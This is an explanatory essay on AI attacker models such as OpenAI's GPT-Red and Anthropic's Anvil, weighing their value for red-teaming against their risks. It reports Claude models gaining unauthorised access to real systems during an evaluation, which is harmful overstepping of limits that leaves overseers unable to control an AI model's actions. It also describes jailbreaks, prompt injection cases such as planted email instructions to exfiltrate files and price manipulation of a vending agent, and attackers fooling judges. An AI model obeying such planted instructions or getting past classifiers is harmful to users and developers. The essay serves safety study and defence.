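# Should we build AI systems whose job is defeating other AIs' safeguards?

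## What an attacker model is

An attacker model is an AI system that someone has built, trained or set up to make another AI system break its own rules. The system under attack, including any filters around it, is called the target. AI companies build attackers to find and repair the weak points of their own models before outsiders exploit them. OpenAI announced an attacker called GPT-Red in July 2026, and Anthropic announced one called Anvil in November. The main objection is that a tool that reliably gets past a model's protections will do so for whoever runs it, and that may not always be its owner.

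### Safeguards and the ways around them

A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from causing harm. The most familiar one is training the model to refuse certain requests, but developers rarely rely on it alone. In a 2026 note on its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists safety training, safety classifiers, access controls and monitoring as layers of defense against misuse for hacking.

A safety classifier is a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic sets its classifiers cautiously so that fewer harmful requests get through, which means they also block some harmless ones. Access controls determine who may use a model. Under vetted access, a company first checks who the users are and what they want the model for. Monitoring mostly detects misuse after it happens. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues,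 2026) describes a version in which Claude writes a short assessment, right after each answer, of whether the conversation was harmful. At a setting that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, this method catches 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags. The company can then act against the account. For instance, before releasing a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic added an option to disable the tool for accounts that show signs of misuse.

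A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. For example, a homework helper might be instructed to give hints but never full solutions. A pupil who gets a full solution by wrapping the question in a story has jailbroken it. That trick may work for only one question. A universal jailbreak works on many harmful requests with little change, so it is far more useful to someone with bad intentions. The damage a jailbreak can do also depends on uplift, the ability a tool adds to what someone could already do. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak today gives no uplift, because every scanner finds the flaw.

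Prompt injection is an instruction that a third party plants in material a model reads, such as an email or a web page, to turn the model against its user. Suppose someone asks an assistant to look up train times, and the timetable page contains a hidden line telling any AI to praise daily exercise. If the assistant's reply praises exercise, the injection has worked. The same method could do serious harm if the hidden line told the assistant to forward the user's files. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind "indirect" and uses "direct" prompt injection for a message from the user that overrides the instructions of the developer who set up the model.

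Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission in order to find its weaknesses. For example, a library might have its staff try to get its new chatbot to reveal borrowers' names. The staff may type exactly what a malicious stranger would, but they have permission and their findings are used differently. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) divides the practice into manual, automated and mixed. It also introduced a white paper on how to run manual red teaming, which involves choosing testers whose expertise fits the risks, deciding which version of the model they get, giving them a workable interface and instructions, and turning their findings into repeatable tests. The version matters because testers who get an early model without safeguards learn what it is capable of, but little about the holes in safeguards added later.

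But people are slow and expensive, so companies automate. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 of developing an internal method, probably involving a lot of automation, that would find jailbreaks at least as well as the combined hundreds of participants in its public reward programme. It declared the goal met in October.

### The attack loop

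Most automated attackers run the same loop. For example, in one of the tasks OpenAI uses to train its models, the developer has told the target never to reveal a certain PIN. The attacker is given the goal of getting the PIN and writes a message. The target answers, probably with a refusal. A judge, which is a model or rule that determines whether an attack has succeeded, then scores the answer. Here the judge can be a line of code that checks whether the answer contains the PIN. The attacker uses the answer and the score to revise its message and tries again, until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

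In the version that Wallace and colleagues built, the attacker writes a draft attack to a file and calls a tool that inserts it into the target's task. The tool returns what the target did and feedback from judges. The attacker may edit only what a real adversary could plausibly reach, such as one search result or the body of one email, and an attack that breaks this limit gets no reward. With the same number of tries at the target, an attacker succeeded more often when it could see the replies and learn from them than when each try was independent.

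The usual measure is the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. If an attacker makes ten attempts in each of ten scenarios, and succeeds once in five of the scenarios and never in the others, its rate is 5% by attempts and 50% by scenarios. Both definitions appear in the literature, sometimes within a single paper.

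In symbols, the contest looks like this:

max over *A*, min over *D*, of E[ *J*(*g*, *x*, *y*) ], with *x* drawn from *A*(*g*) and *y* drawn from *D*(*x*)

*A* is the attacker and *D* is the target, or defender. The goal is *g*, the input the attacker writes to achieve it is *x*, and the target's answer is *y*. *J* is the judge's score, say from 0 if the attack fails completely to 1 if it succeeds completely. E means the expected value, which is the average over many goals and many runs. An average is necessary because both models can produce different text each time. The attacker changes to raise this average, and the defender changes to lower it. If *J* can only be 0 or 1, the average is the attack success rate by attempts.

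Often only one side is optimised, as when a company tests a finished model by holding *D* fixed and maximising over *A*. When *D* does learn, minimising *J* alone would be a mistake, because a target that refuses everything scores perfectly but is useless. Wallace and colleagues therefore also reward the defender in prompt-injection tasks for finishing its user's task, which makes the rewards "typically asymmetric". For jailbreaks they stay closer to the formula. A rubric scores how near the answer comes to the most harmful one possible, and the attacker tries to raise that score while the defender tries to lower it. In both cases the formula uses a judge's score instead of harm itself, so an attacker can also gain by fooling the judge.

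### Where the idea came from

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the basic scheme, developed at DeepMind, in which an attacker model writes test questions, a target model replies, and a classifier picks out the bad replies. The attacker was Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and the target was a chatbot based on Gopher. The researchers gave the attacker the opening of a list of questions to ask someone and let it continue the list. Of half a million questions, 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

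They then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Here the attacker was rewarded for drawing offensive replies from the chatbot, and the best version succeeded more than 40% of the time. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. A stronger penalty for drifting away from its original way of writing gave questions about as varied and as difficult as those of paid human adversaries. However, 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, against at most 19% for the trained attackers. Perez and colleagues concluded that the method complements manual testing but cannot guarantee finding every serious failure.

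OpenAI tried to solve the one-trick problem two years later in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). A language model first drew up a long list of different goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for the judge. A second model then learned to write attacks for those goals, making several attempts in a row. Its reward multiplied together the success of the attack, its closeness to an example for the goal (on the first attempt), its difference from earlier attempts (on later ones) and a penalty for length. Because the terms multiply, a poor score on success, closeness or difference lowers the whole reward, however good the other scores are. The length penalty has less effect, since it removes at most half of the reward. The jailbreak tests used smaller models to attack GPT-4 Turbo.

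| Attacker | Success rate, by attempts | Variety of attacks | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Trained for success and for difference from earlier attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, with difference measured on style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Higher numbers mean more variety. Giving up some success for variety is clearly good for a developer, who learns very little from the thousandth copy of one attack. The gap in success, however, disappears if one counts only the best of the ten attempts in each sequence, because the attacker trained for success alone and the one also rewarded for difference then both reach 100%. These rates also come from a general filter for unsafe text. When judged by whether the target did the specific thing on the list, the attackers that made several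 attempts succeeded about 3% of the time. They had learned to get something unsafe from the target but largely ignored which unsafe thing they were supposed to get.

### Four kinds of attacker

The simplest attacker is a general model that someone asks to attack another model. It needs no extra training and little preparation. Perez and colleagues typically spent a few minutes adjusting a prompt for each new behaviour they wanted to test. In 2022, most attacks produced this way failed. Wallace and colleagues report that by 2026 OpenAI's general model GPT-5.5, writing a single attack without any access to the target, roughly matched human red-teamers on a set of prompt-injection scenarios.

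The same general model becomes much better at attacking inside an attack system, which supplies tools, memory, access to the target and often many runs at once. Anvil is one such system. According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese technology press report, it starts many independent Claude runs in parallel, which researchers can give some opening strategies, and each run adjusts its requests to the target's replies. The skill comes mainly from Claude, and Anthropic adds the software around it.

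A trained attacker's skill is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so anyone who copied the weights would have the skill. GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5 and was then trained on attack tasks through reinforcement learning, with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for that stage of its recent commercial models.

An attacker model can also be used to train another model. In adversarial training, a model is trained on attacks so that it learns to resist them. In self-play, the attacker and its defenders train together and adapt to each other. An attacker used in these ways never has to interact with outside users. These methods overlap in practice, since OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play and then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company keeps the attacker separate from the models it deploys.

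An attacker model's own safeguards tend to interfere with its work, whatever kind of attacker it is. Beutel and colleagues started from a model without safeguards because one with them might refuse to do red teaming. 智东西 reports that with Anvil, safeguards on the attacking model blocked up to 97% of sessions, most of them at the first request. A working attacker therefore usually lacks some safeguards, which is itself a risk.

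### Hard cases

An attacker model is an AI that someone has set up to make another AI break its rules. A model tuned for breaking into software exploits flaws in code, so it isn't an attacker model for that reason alone, but this doesn't make it any less dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for an evaluation, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. None of these incidents required getting another AI to misbehave. A hacking model becomes an attacker model if someone directs it to make a company's AI assistant leak data.

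A model with its refusals removed will answer harmful requests itself, but it isn't attacking anything. People remove refusals from models with open weights, which are files that anyone can download, run and alter, and that nobody can recall. Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, tried to repair one of these stripped models. They had an OpenAI model spend twelve hours training better behaviour back into a version of Google's Gemma without its refusals. A stripped model is still convenient raw material for building an attacker model, for the reason just given about refusals.

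A fixed list of known attacks also falls outside the definition. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) released 38,961 attacks that people had written against Anthropic's early models. Anyone can replay such a list against a new model, which is a useful way to check that old holes remain closed. But the list doesn't change when a model refuses, and a model trained on it can learn to recognise those particular attacks while staying open to an adversary who adapts. Even fresh lists have limits. Wallace and colleagues found that attacks an early version of GPT-Red had found against one defender often failed against others. A list is better thought of as something an attacker model produces. How to handle it needs to be decided separately, because it can cause harm long after the attacker has been switched off.

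### The question

Building an attacker model involves more than a yes-or-no decision. Anyone with a capable general model and weak safeguards on it already has the simplest kind of attacker. A developer can still decide whether to go further, with an attack system or special training, and how strong to make the result. The developer also decides whether to keep the attacker to itself, give vetted outsiders access, or release the weights to everyone. Finally, it decides what to do with the attacks the model finds. It can use them in training, keep them in a locked archive, pass them to other companies whose models may share the flaw, or publish them. OpenAI warned in 2024 that exposing a little-known jailbreak could speed up misuse.

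## Does an attacker model find flaws that people miss?

The argument for testing safeguards with an attacker model has four premises:

1. Determined people will attack the safeguards.
2. Human testers can't find enough of the flaws before release.
3. An attacker model finds flaws that real attackers would use.
4. Developers fix what it finds.

The argument depends on all four. A developer gains nothing from finding flaws that nobody would exploit or that nobody fixes. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's Anvil.

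### Who attacks

People clearly do attack safeguards. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking actor called Trim who built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. Someone whose product depends on a jailbreak has a strong reason to look for another when the first stops working.

Safeguards matter more when a model may have dangerous knowledge. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which announced new rules on dangerous capabilities in February 2026, Claude models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The company can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, although passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high.

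According to 智东西, Anthropic believes attackers can spend weeks or months on a released model, while the developer has hours or days to finish its safety tests before release.

### What human testers found

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype of Anthropic's safety classifiers that withstood thousands of hours of human attempts at a universal jailbreak, though it also refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic also ran a public jailbreaking contest with eight levels. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Four teams shared $55,000. One passed every level with a universal jailbreak, one used something close to universal, and two used several separate jailbreaks.

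Anthropic continued to pay outsiders to find flaws. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invites researchers to look for universal jailbreaks in classifiers it hasn't yet deployed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, describes a later design that needs much less computing power. In more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, no attack got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model gives.

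A clean result like that may mean that the system has few holes, or that the testers lacked the skill or time to find them. Human testing alone can't distinguish these cases, because the testers find nothing in either.

More recent rounds left the same doubt. 智东西 reports that testers in one bounty round on the biological weapons classifiers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a severe jailbreak for one of eight test questions and weaker ones for three others. Two teams of outside experts testing safeguards against hacking spent more than 225 hours and sent more than 42,000 requests without finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

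These are small efforts by the standards of a serious adversary. The 430 hours come to about 60 a week, less than two people would work full time. A government that assigned fifty people to the task would match that total in just over a day.

### Anvil against the bounty hunters

Anthropic set a goal of matching its whole bounty programme with an internal method. In the text of that goal, dated 19 February 2026, it wrote that it might need to stop people more sophisticated than any it could simulate with bounties, and that it hoped to stay ahead even of state-sponsored teams. It had "moderate confidence" of success and gave itself until 1 January 2027. To test whether it had succeeded, Anthropic was to report on whether the internal findings, taken together, were more substantial than the bounty hunters'.

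Anthropic declared success on 6 October. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) describes the test. Anthropic combined eight questions from the bounty programme with three generations of classifier that it had used in its products, to make 24 pairs. For each pair, it compared the automated system's results with the best human submission from bounties held between 20 April and 11 September. The system found a more severe jailbreak in 23 pairs and an equally severe one in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had stayed open for weeks or months.

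This shows that, at least for these classifiers, the right explanation of the human results is that the flaws existed and the bounty hunters missed the worst of them.

The score of 23 out of 24 makes Anvil look slightly better than it is, because the pairs reuse the same eight questions and so aren't 24 independent trials. Measuring elapsed time also favours a system that can run many copies of itself at once. Counting requests is fairer, and 智东西 reports that Anvil's jailbreaks were more severe on average for the same number of requests. Anthropic also compared three universal jailbreaks from Anvil with the best two from the latest bounty, and Anvil's did better on average and in the worst case.

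However, a bounty is an imperfect measure of human ability because it includes only what people choose to submit for the money on offer. Someone with an excellent jailbreak may prefer to keep it or sell it elsewhere. Anvil clearly beat the bounty programme, but nobody yet knows whether it would beat a well-paid government team.

### Hacking tasks and a strict definition

For the biological questions, the target only had to give away information. The hacking tests were harder, because the target had to complete a whole task in a simulated environment without setting off the classifiers. Anthropic paired six tasks with four versions of its models, for 24 pairs again. Anvil broke all 24, and the first success on each pair took between half an hour and three and a half hours.

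Outside experts tried 22 of the pairs and claimed 11 breaches. Anthropic checked their records and disallowed nine. In those nine, according to 智东西, the experts had used a second model with weak safeguards or none to write or run some of the attack code. Anthropic counts a breach only if the protected target carries out every step itself.

The strict definition makes sense as a test of a safeguard, because if an unprotected helper did the difficult part, the protected model may have given very little uplift. But someone who gets half of a working attack from Claude and the other half from an open-weights model still has a working attack. The experts' record is 2 out of 22 for getting Claude to do the whole job, and 11 out of 22 for finishing the job with some help from Claude. Anvil is ahead on both measures, but by much less on the second.

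Despite Anvil's clean sweep, the safeguards did make attacks harder. In a wider set of hacking tests, most tasks took Anvil 100 to 1,000 messages with the safeguards off and 1,000 to 10,000 with them on. The cost of an attack rose by a factor of up to 28. Sending more messages also gives the company's monitoring more chances to detect the attacker's account.

A passing result on an automated test also becomes outdated quickly. Anthropic's previous best automated attacker completed 75 of 124 hacking tasks. Anvil completed 118 on a similar budget, with better tools for exploring complicated attacks and probing the classifiers. A developer relying on the older system would have wrongly counted 43 of those tasks as safe.

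### Speed and variety

An attacker model could be useful because it finds the same flaws faster than people do, or because it finds different ones. The evidence for speed comes mainly from a third set of tests, in which Anvil and a group of human experts both tried to extract the text Claude reasons in, which users don't see. A rival company could use this text to train its own model.

Anvil needed 435 requests to get its first serious leak. The experts needed about 102,200:

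102,200 ÷ 435 ≈ 235

The factor of 235 compares only two first successes, so luck may account for some of it. A more reliable comparison is that Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 target tasks by the point where the experts got their first leak. Over the whole exercise, the experts sent about 2.04 million requests and Anvil sent about 132,000.

The experts must have been using scripts. 智东西 reports that they took a little over 27 hours to find their first serious leak, and 102,200 requests in that time is about one per second. The comparison is therefore between people with ordinary software and an AI that can read each reply and decide what to try next. The worst leaks the two sides found were about equally severe, so Anvil's advantage here was its speed and the number of tasks it could cover.

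To compare the variety of attacks, Anthropic took samples of people's and Anvil's attack records from the biological tests and had Claude sort them by type of strategy. Claude found 54 types. People and Anvil both used 30 of them, only people used 18, and only Anvil used 6.

Share lost without people: 18 ÷ 54 = 1/3

Share lost without Anvil: 6 ÷ 54 = 1/9

People tried 48 types of strategy and Anvil tried 36, with 30 in common. On these numbers, Anvil misses more kinds of attack than people do (18 against 6), but it is better at making attacks work. Anvil had the higher average score on 21 of the 30 shared strategies, and the median score was 0.65 for the strategies only Anvil used, compared with 0.38 for those only people used. The exact counts depend on the samples and on how Claude separated one strategy from another, but the difference between 18 and 6 is probably too large to be explained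 by how Claude sorted them.

The 18 human strategies are worth pursuing despite their low scores. Anvil got better results than people did with most of the strategies they both used, and it might do the same with these. It would be sensible to test this by giving Anvil the 18 as opening strategies. This is also a practical reason to keep paying human testers, whose ideas are more valuable when an attacker model can develop them.

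### Would real attackers use the same flaws?

Anvil used 30 of the 48 strategies that people used, so its search at least overlaps with theirs. But it can also probe the scores that a classifier gives to each request, while an outsider usually learns only whether the request got through. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers direct access to the same scores, which let them refine their attacks. An outsider may take much longer to find a flaw that was found using these scores, or may never find it.

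Such flaws can still be real. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that its automated attack beat Anthropic's classifiers without inside access. Human red teamers had spent more than 3,700 hours attacking those classifiers, with only one full success. Inside access seems to speed up the discovery of flaws that a capable outsider could find anyway.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested four families of automated attack on two well-defended models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. It used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and had three models check each apparent success. Most of the two models' remaining failures came from attacks that adapt to the target, as Anvil does. Real attackers also adapt, since they can read a refusal and try something else.

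Some researchers doubt that the field is looking for the right flaws. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) agree that red teaming has exposed critical weaknesses in models trained to refuse. But they think that the many conference papers on the subject, taken together, don't prioritize the right problems. Their roadmap focuses on the safety of whole systems. Anvil largely avoids this criticism because it attacks the model and its classifiers together, and the hacking tests require a finished task instead of text that only sounds dangerous.

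### A company that grades its own test

Anthropic built Anvil, chose the questions, graded the answers and declared its own goal met. Radar Digital points out that the company presented no independent validation. Anthropic also had something to gain, because it could then take the goal, titled "World-class internal red-teaming", off its public list of unfinished work.

Two things count in Anthropic's favour. It published the terms of the comparison in February, before it had the results, so it couldn't choose an easier standard afterwards. It also reported that its attacker broke every hacking pair it tried, which is awkward for the company. A developer that only wanted to look safe would prefer a test in which nothing got through.

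The published terms were fairly loose, though. The goal covered classifiers "focused on chemical and biological weapons", but the comparison used to close it covered only biological ones. The outcome also depended on whether one set of jailbreaks was more substantial than another, which leaves a lot of room for judgment.

UK AISI's work supports the general finding that automated attacks can succeed where people mostly fail, but it can't confirm particular figures such as 23 out of 24. To confirm those, someone outside Anthropic would have to grade a sample of the jailbreaks without knowing which came from Anvil and which from people. Anthropic promised only a report of its own for the red-teaming goal, but it could extend its existing procedure for outside review. According to the version history in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees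 the company, has been able since April 2026 to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

### What happens to the flaws

Developers repair some of the flaws that testers find. Anthropic's original classifiers checked requests and answers separately, and people got past them by spreading the harmful meaning across the two. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the repair, a single classifier that reads each answer together with the request. This change cut human testers' successful jailbreaks by more than half. Anthropic also patched its safeguards in response to flaws that government testers found, and in one case redesigned them.

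Anvil's clearest contribution to repairs is in protecting Claude's hidden reasoning. Anthropic built a library of 79 test sessions, each of which pairs a task with a strategy that had already worked. With the library, a test of a new classifier takes about three hours instead of a day, and it still ranks the different versions in the same order. Researchers can therefore change a classifier and find out the same day whether the change helped. 智东西 gives these results for earlier and later versions of the safeguards:

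| Measure | Model | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fixed, replayed attacks that the classifier missed | | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil needed before half its sessions got a serious leak | Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| The same | Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Success rate of extraction in real traffic | Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| The same | Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

The later classifier catches nearly all the old attacks, but the improvement is much smaller against Anvil, which can look for new ones. Anvil can still extract information after the repairs, though it needs about three times as many requests as before. Nine thousand requests is not a lot for an organised attacker, given that the human experts sent two million.

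The real traffic figures matter most because they concern people Anthropic didn't hire. They fell a long way, but Anthropic doesn't attribute the whole drop to Anvil. The company made several other improvements over the same period, so it can say only that real attacks fell as results in Anvil's tests improved. *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction by Up to 99%* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports on new protections that the company announced in October, which may be among those other improvements.

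The success rate could also fall without any improvement in safeguards if the most skilled attackers moved to another company's model, because the remaining attempts would come mostly from amateurs and would fail more often. Anthropic could separate these effects by applying a new classifier to a random half of its traffic first and comparing the two halves. That would be reasonable when the danger is a rival copying Claude's reasoning, but much harder to defend for biological weapons, where leaving a known flaw in half the traffic could lead to deaths.

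The traffic figures are also limited to attempts to extract hidden reasoning, which are common enough to yield a success rate. Serious attempts to get help with a biological weapon are presumably much rarer, so traffic would show little about whether repairs to the classifiers meant to block them had worked.

### Red teaming for show

Red teaming can be security theatre, a measure that looks protective but changes very little. A company could run an attacker model for months, publish an impressive number of testing hours, and then release its product on the planned date whatever the attacker found.

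According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company used more than 700,000 GPU hours, measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks before the preview of GPT-5.6. A single A100 would have needed about 80 years. This search was in addition to work by human experts and outside testers.

The figure shows that OpenAI took the search seriously enough to devote a lot of computing power to it, but a poor search can use as many chips as a good one. It would be much more informative to know how many distinct flaws the search found, how serious they were, and how many still worked after the repairs. OpenAI says that when someone reports a jailbreak, staff reproduce it, put a mitigation in place and test again, and that the automated search continues after release. The main GPT-5.6 model did about as well as GPT-5.5 on a jailbreak test that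 leaves out the classifiers, so if the long search made the product safer, most of the benefit is probably in the layers around the model.

The best answer to the charge of theatre would be a costly decision that the company made because of a test. Redesigning a classifier is a fairly cheap example, and delaying a product costs more. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic has put off its next model to develop new protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January. This shows that Anthropic will hold back a model over safety and security. However, the concern was unauthorised hacking, which is broader than jailbreaks, and the delay isn't evidence that a bad result from Anvil would be enough to stop a release.

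Anthropic attached no such consequence to its red-teaming goal. The company committed to finding jailbreaks and comparing them with the bounty hunters', and it could have met that goal without fixing any of them. The objection is therefore fair, but it applies to the rules around the test. An attacker model gives a developer better information, but someone still has to decide in advance what the developer must do with it.

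### Attackers who wait

Even if attacks in real traffic stopped completely, that might prove very little. Each time someone uses a jailbreak, the company's monitoring may detect it, and the company can then fix the flaw. A government agency with a good jailbreak may therefore save it until it needs it.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that some skilled group has a serious jailbreak for its model. If no such jailbreak exists, a month of traffic will look quiet 95% of the time, with false alarms in the rest. If one exists and its owners use it freely, the month will look quiet only 10% of the time. After a quiet month, the probability that there is no such jailbreak is then:

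0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.10) ≈ 90%

But if the owners are holding it back, the month might look quiet 80% of the time:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%

In the first case the developer has learned a lot from the quiet month. In the second it has learned almost nothing.

Not every attacker can wait. Trim was selling a product, and customers expect a product to work right away. Waiting is also risky because a new model or classifier may fix the flaw by accident, and Anthropic's comparison alone covered three generations of classifier. Holding back makes most sense for someone who needs a jailbreak only once, for something very harmful. In those cases, the developer most needs to know about the flaw and is least likely to learn of it from its traffic.

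This makes quiet traffic weak evidence that the repairs worked, but it also strengthens the case for an attacker model. If the worst attackers won't reveal their methods until it is too late, the developer has to look for the holes itself, and Anvil found worse ones in two days than the bounty hunters found in months. But Anvil can't show that no holes are left. It missed a third of the strategies in Anthropic's own count, and a patient attacker may be relying on one of those.

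## Does training against an attacker make models safer?

Anvil gives Anthropic a list of flaws, but its staff then have to fix them by redesigning a classifier or changing some other safeguard. OpenAI uses GPT-Red more directly, training its next model on the attacks so that the model itself learns to resist them.

The argument for training against an attacker model is that it can supply far more attacks than people can, and more varied ones, and that a model trained on enough of them will also resist attacks it has never seen. The argument depends mostly on that last claim. Suppose a model keeps obeying instructions that someone has planted in an email. Training could teach it to recognise the wording of those particular instructions, or teach it the general rule that text inside an email doesn't come from the user. Either lesson would give the model an excellent score against the attacker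 it trained against, but only the general rule would help against a new attacker.

OpenAI says that human exercises produce valuable examples, but too few, and with too little variety, to train a model. The claim about quantity is easy to accept, but the claim about variety is less convincing. People used more types of strategy than Anvil did, and OpenAI itself wrote in 2024 that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or came up with new ones that didn't work.

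### How GPT-Red learned to attack

Self-play needs a clear rule for who has won, because a loose one would count many failed attacks as successes. OpenAI built a large set of scenarios, each with a threat model that states what the attacker controls and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red, the attacker, might control part of a file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool. In an invented example, a user asks for a summary of the day's emails and GPT-Red controls one of them. It wins only if the assistant sends a certain document to an outside address, not if the summary is merely garbled.

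GPT-Red trained against a varied group of defender models, which were learning at the same time. As the defenders improved, earlier attacks stopped working, which pushed GPT-Red towards stronger and more varied ones. Having many defenders also made it harder for GPT-Red to succeed by exploiting the quirks of a single model.

OpenAI says the computing power it used for this training was unprecedented for work purely on safety. By the end, GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5.

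OpenAI keeps the finished attacker separate so that GPT-5.6, which trained on its prompt injections, gets the resistance without the skill at attacking.

### Tests of the attacker

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios and goals it hadn't trained on by recreating the setting of a public contest. In that contest, described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), 464 people made 272,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection and succeeded 8,648 times. GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

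That gap is far too large to be luck, but the conditions weren't equal. Contestants attacked several companies' models, so they didn't give all their effort to GPT-5.1, and none of them had to cover every scenario. GPT-Red is clearly better than a crowd of contestants at working through a list of scenarios. The result is weaker evidence of how it compares with a skilled team paid to break one particular system.

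The second test used a live target, Vendy, an AI agent built by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red got a description of the system and a simulated copy on which it could try attacks and watch how the agent responded. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the agent to order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, and new safeguards were in testing when it published the result.

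Attacks developed on a copy worked on the original, which is more convincing than a benchmark score, although the stakes were small. Many real attackers wouldn't have such a faithful copy, but they could make one fairly easily if the target were a product anyone can install.

The third test had ten scenarios, in which the attacker tried to steal data from a coding agent running GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red succeeded in more of them than GPT-5.5 did with only a prompt, and it used less text. OpenAI ran the comparison to study the effect of its training procedure, but with so few scenarios, the results give only a rough idea of that effect.

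### What GPT-5.6 gained

A strong attacker doesn't guarantee a strong defender, so the results for GPT-5.6 matter more. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection, Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 versions, failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. Against GPT-Red's own direct injections, Sol failed 0.05% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports this rate per attempt, and the attacker controls only one message in each attempt.

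Even when the average is this low, one type of attack can succeed much more often. An early version of GPT-Red found a new class of direct injection that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. The success rate of these attacks against Sol is "below 10%", which is far lower but could still be a hundred times the average.

Sol also did much worse when the instructions arrived in outside material. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a 3.77% success rate for GPT-Red's indirect injections, about 75 times the direct rate. Indirect injection is more worrying for most users because the attacker is a stranger and the files at risk are their own.

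GPT-Red's contribution to the progress is hard to determine. OpenAI has trained every model since GPT-5.3 on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors. But on a test of known injections in connected apps, resistance rose from 64.9% for GPT-5.1 to 97.1% for GPT-5.2, before training included those attacks. On a harder test involving search and tool calls, resistance was only 56.8% for GPT-5.2, then rose to 69.7% for GPT-5.4 and 91.0% for Sol. These later gains are consistent with the attackers helping on harder cases, though OpenAI also changed much else between those models.

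### Rare failures and many attempts

A failure rate of 0.05% is one in 2,000, which sounds very safe until someone tries thousands of times. If each attempt has the same probability *p* of success, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.0005, this gives:

1,000 attempts: 1 − 0.9995^1,000 ≈ 39%

10,000 attempts: 1 − 0.9995^10,000 ≈ 99%

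An attacker with a script can make 10,000 attempts in an afternoon if nothing stops it. Indirect injection may not require a script because, as Anthropic points out, a single text on a public page can reach every agent that reads it.

However, attempts are almost certainly not independent. In one test of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which the model operates a computer. With extended reasoning on and no additional safeguards, 0.54% of the attempts succeeded, or about 15 out of 2,800. If those successes had been independent, the attacker should have broken most of the scenarios:

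14 × (1 − 0.9946^200) ≈ 9

It succeeded in only one of the 14 scenarios, at a rate of about 7.5%, and failed every time in the other 13. The average across all 14 therefore understates the danger about fourteenfold for someone in a situation like the first and greatly overstates it for everyone else. GPT-5.6 Sol's results were also uneven, though less so. On a set of injections written by people, a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed 38% of the time, but the measured figure was 20.0%.

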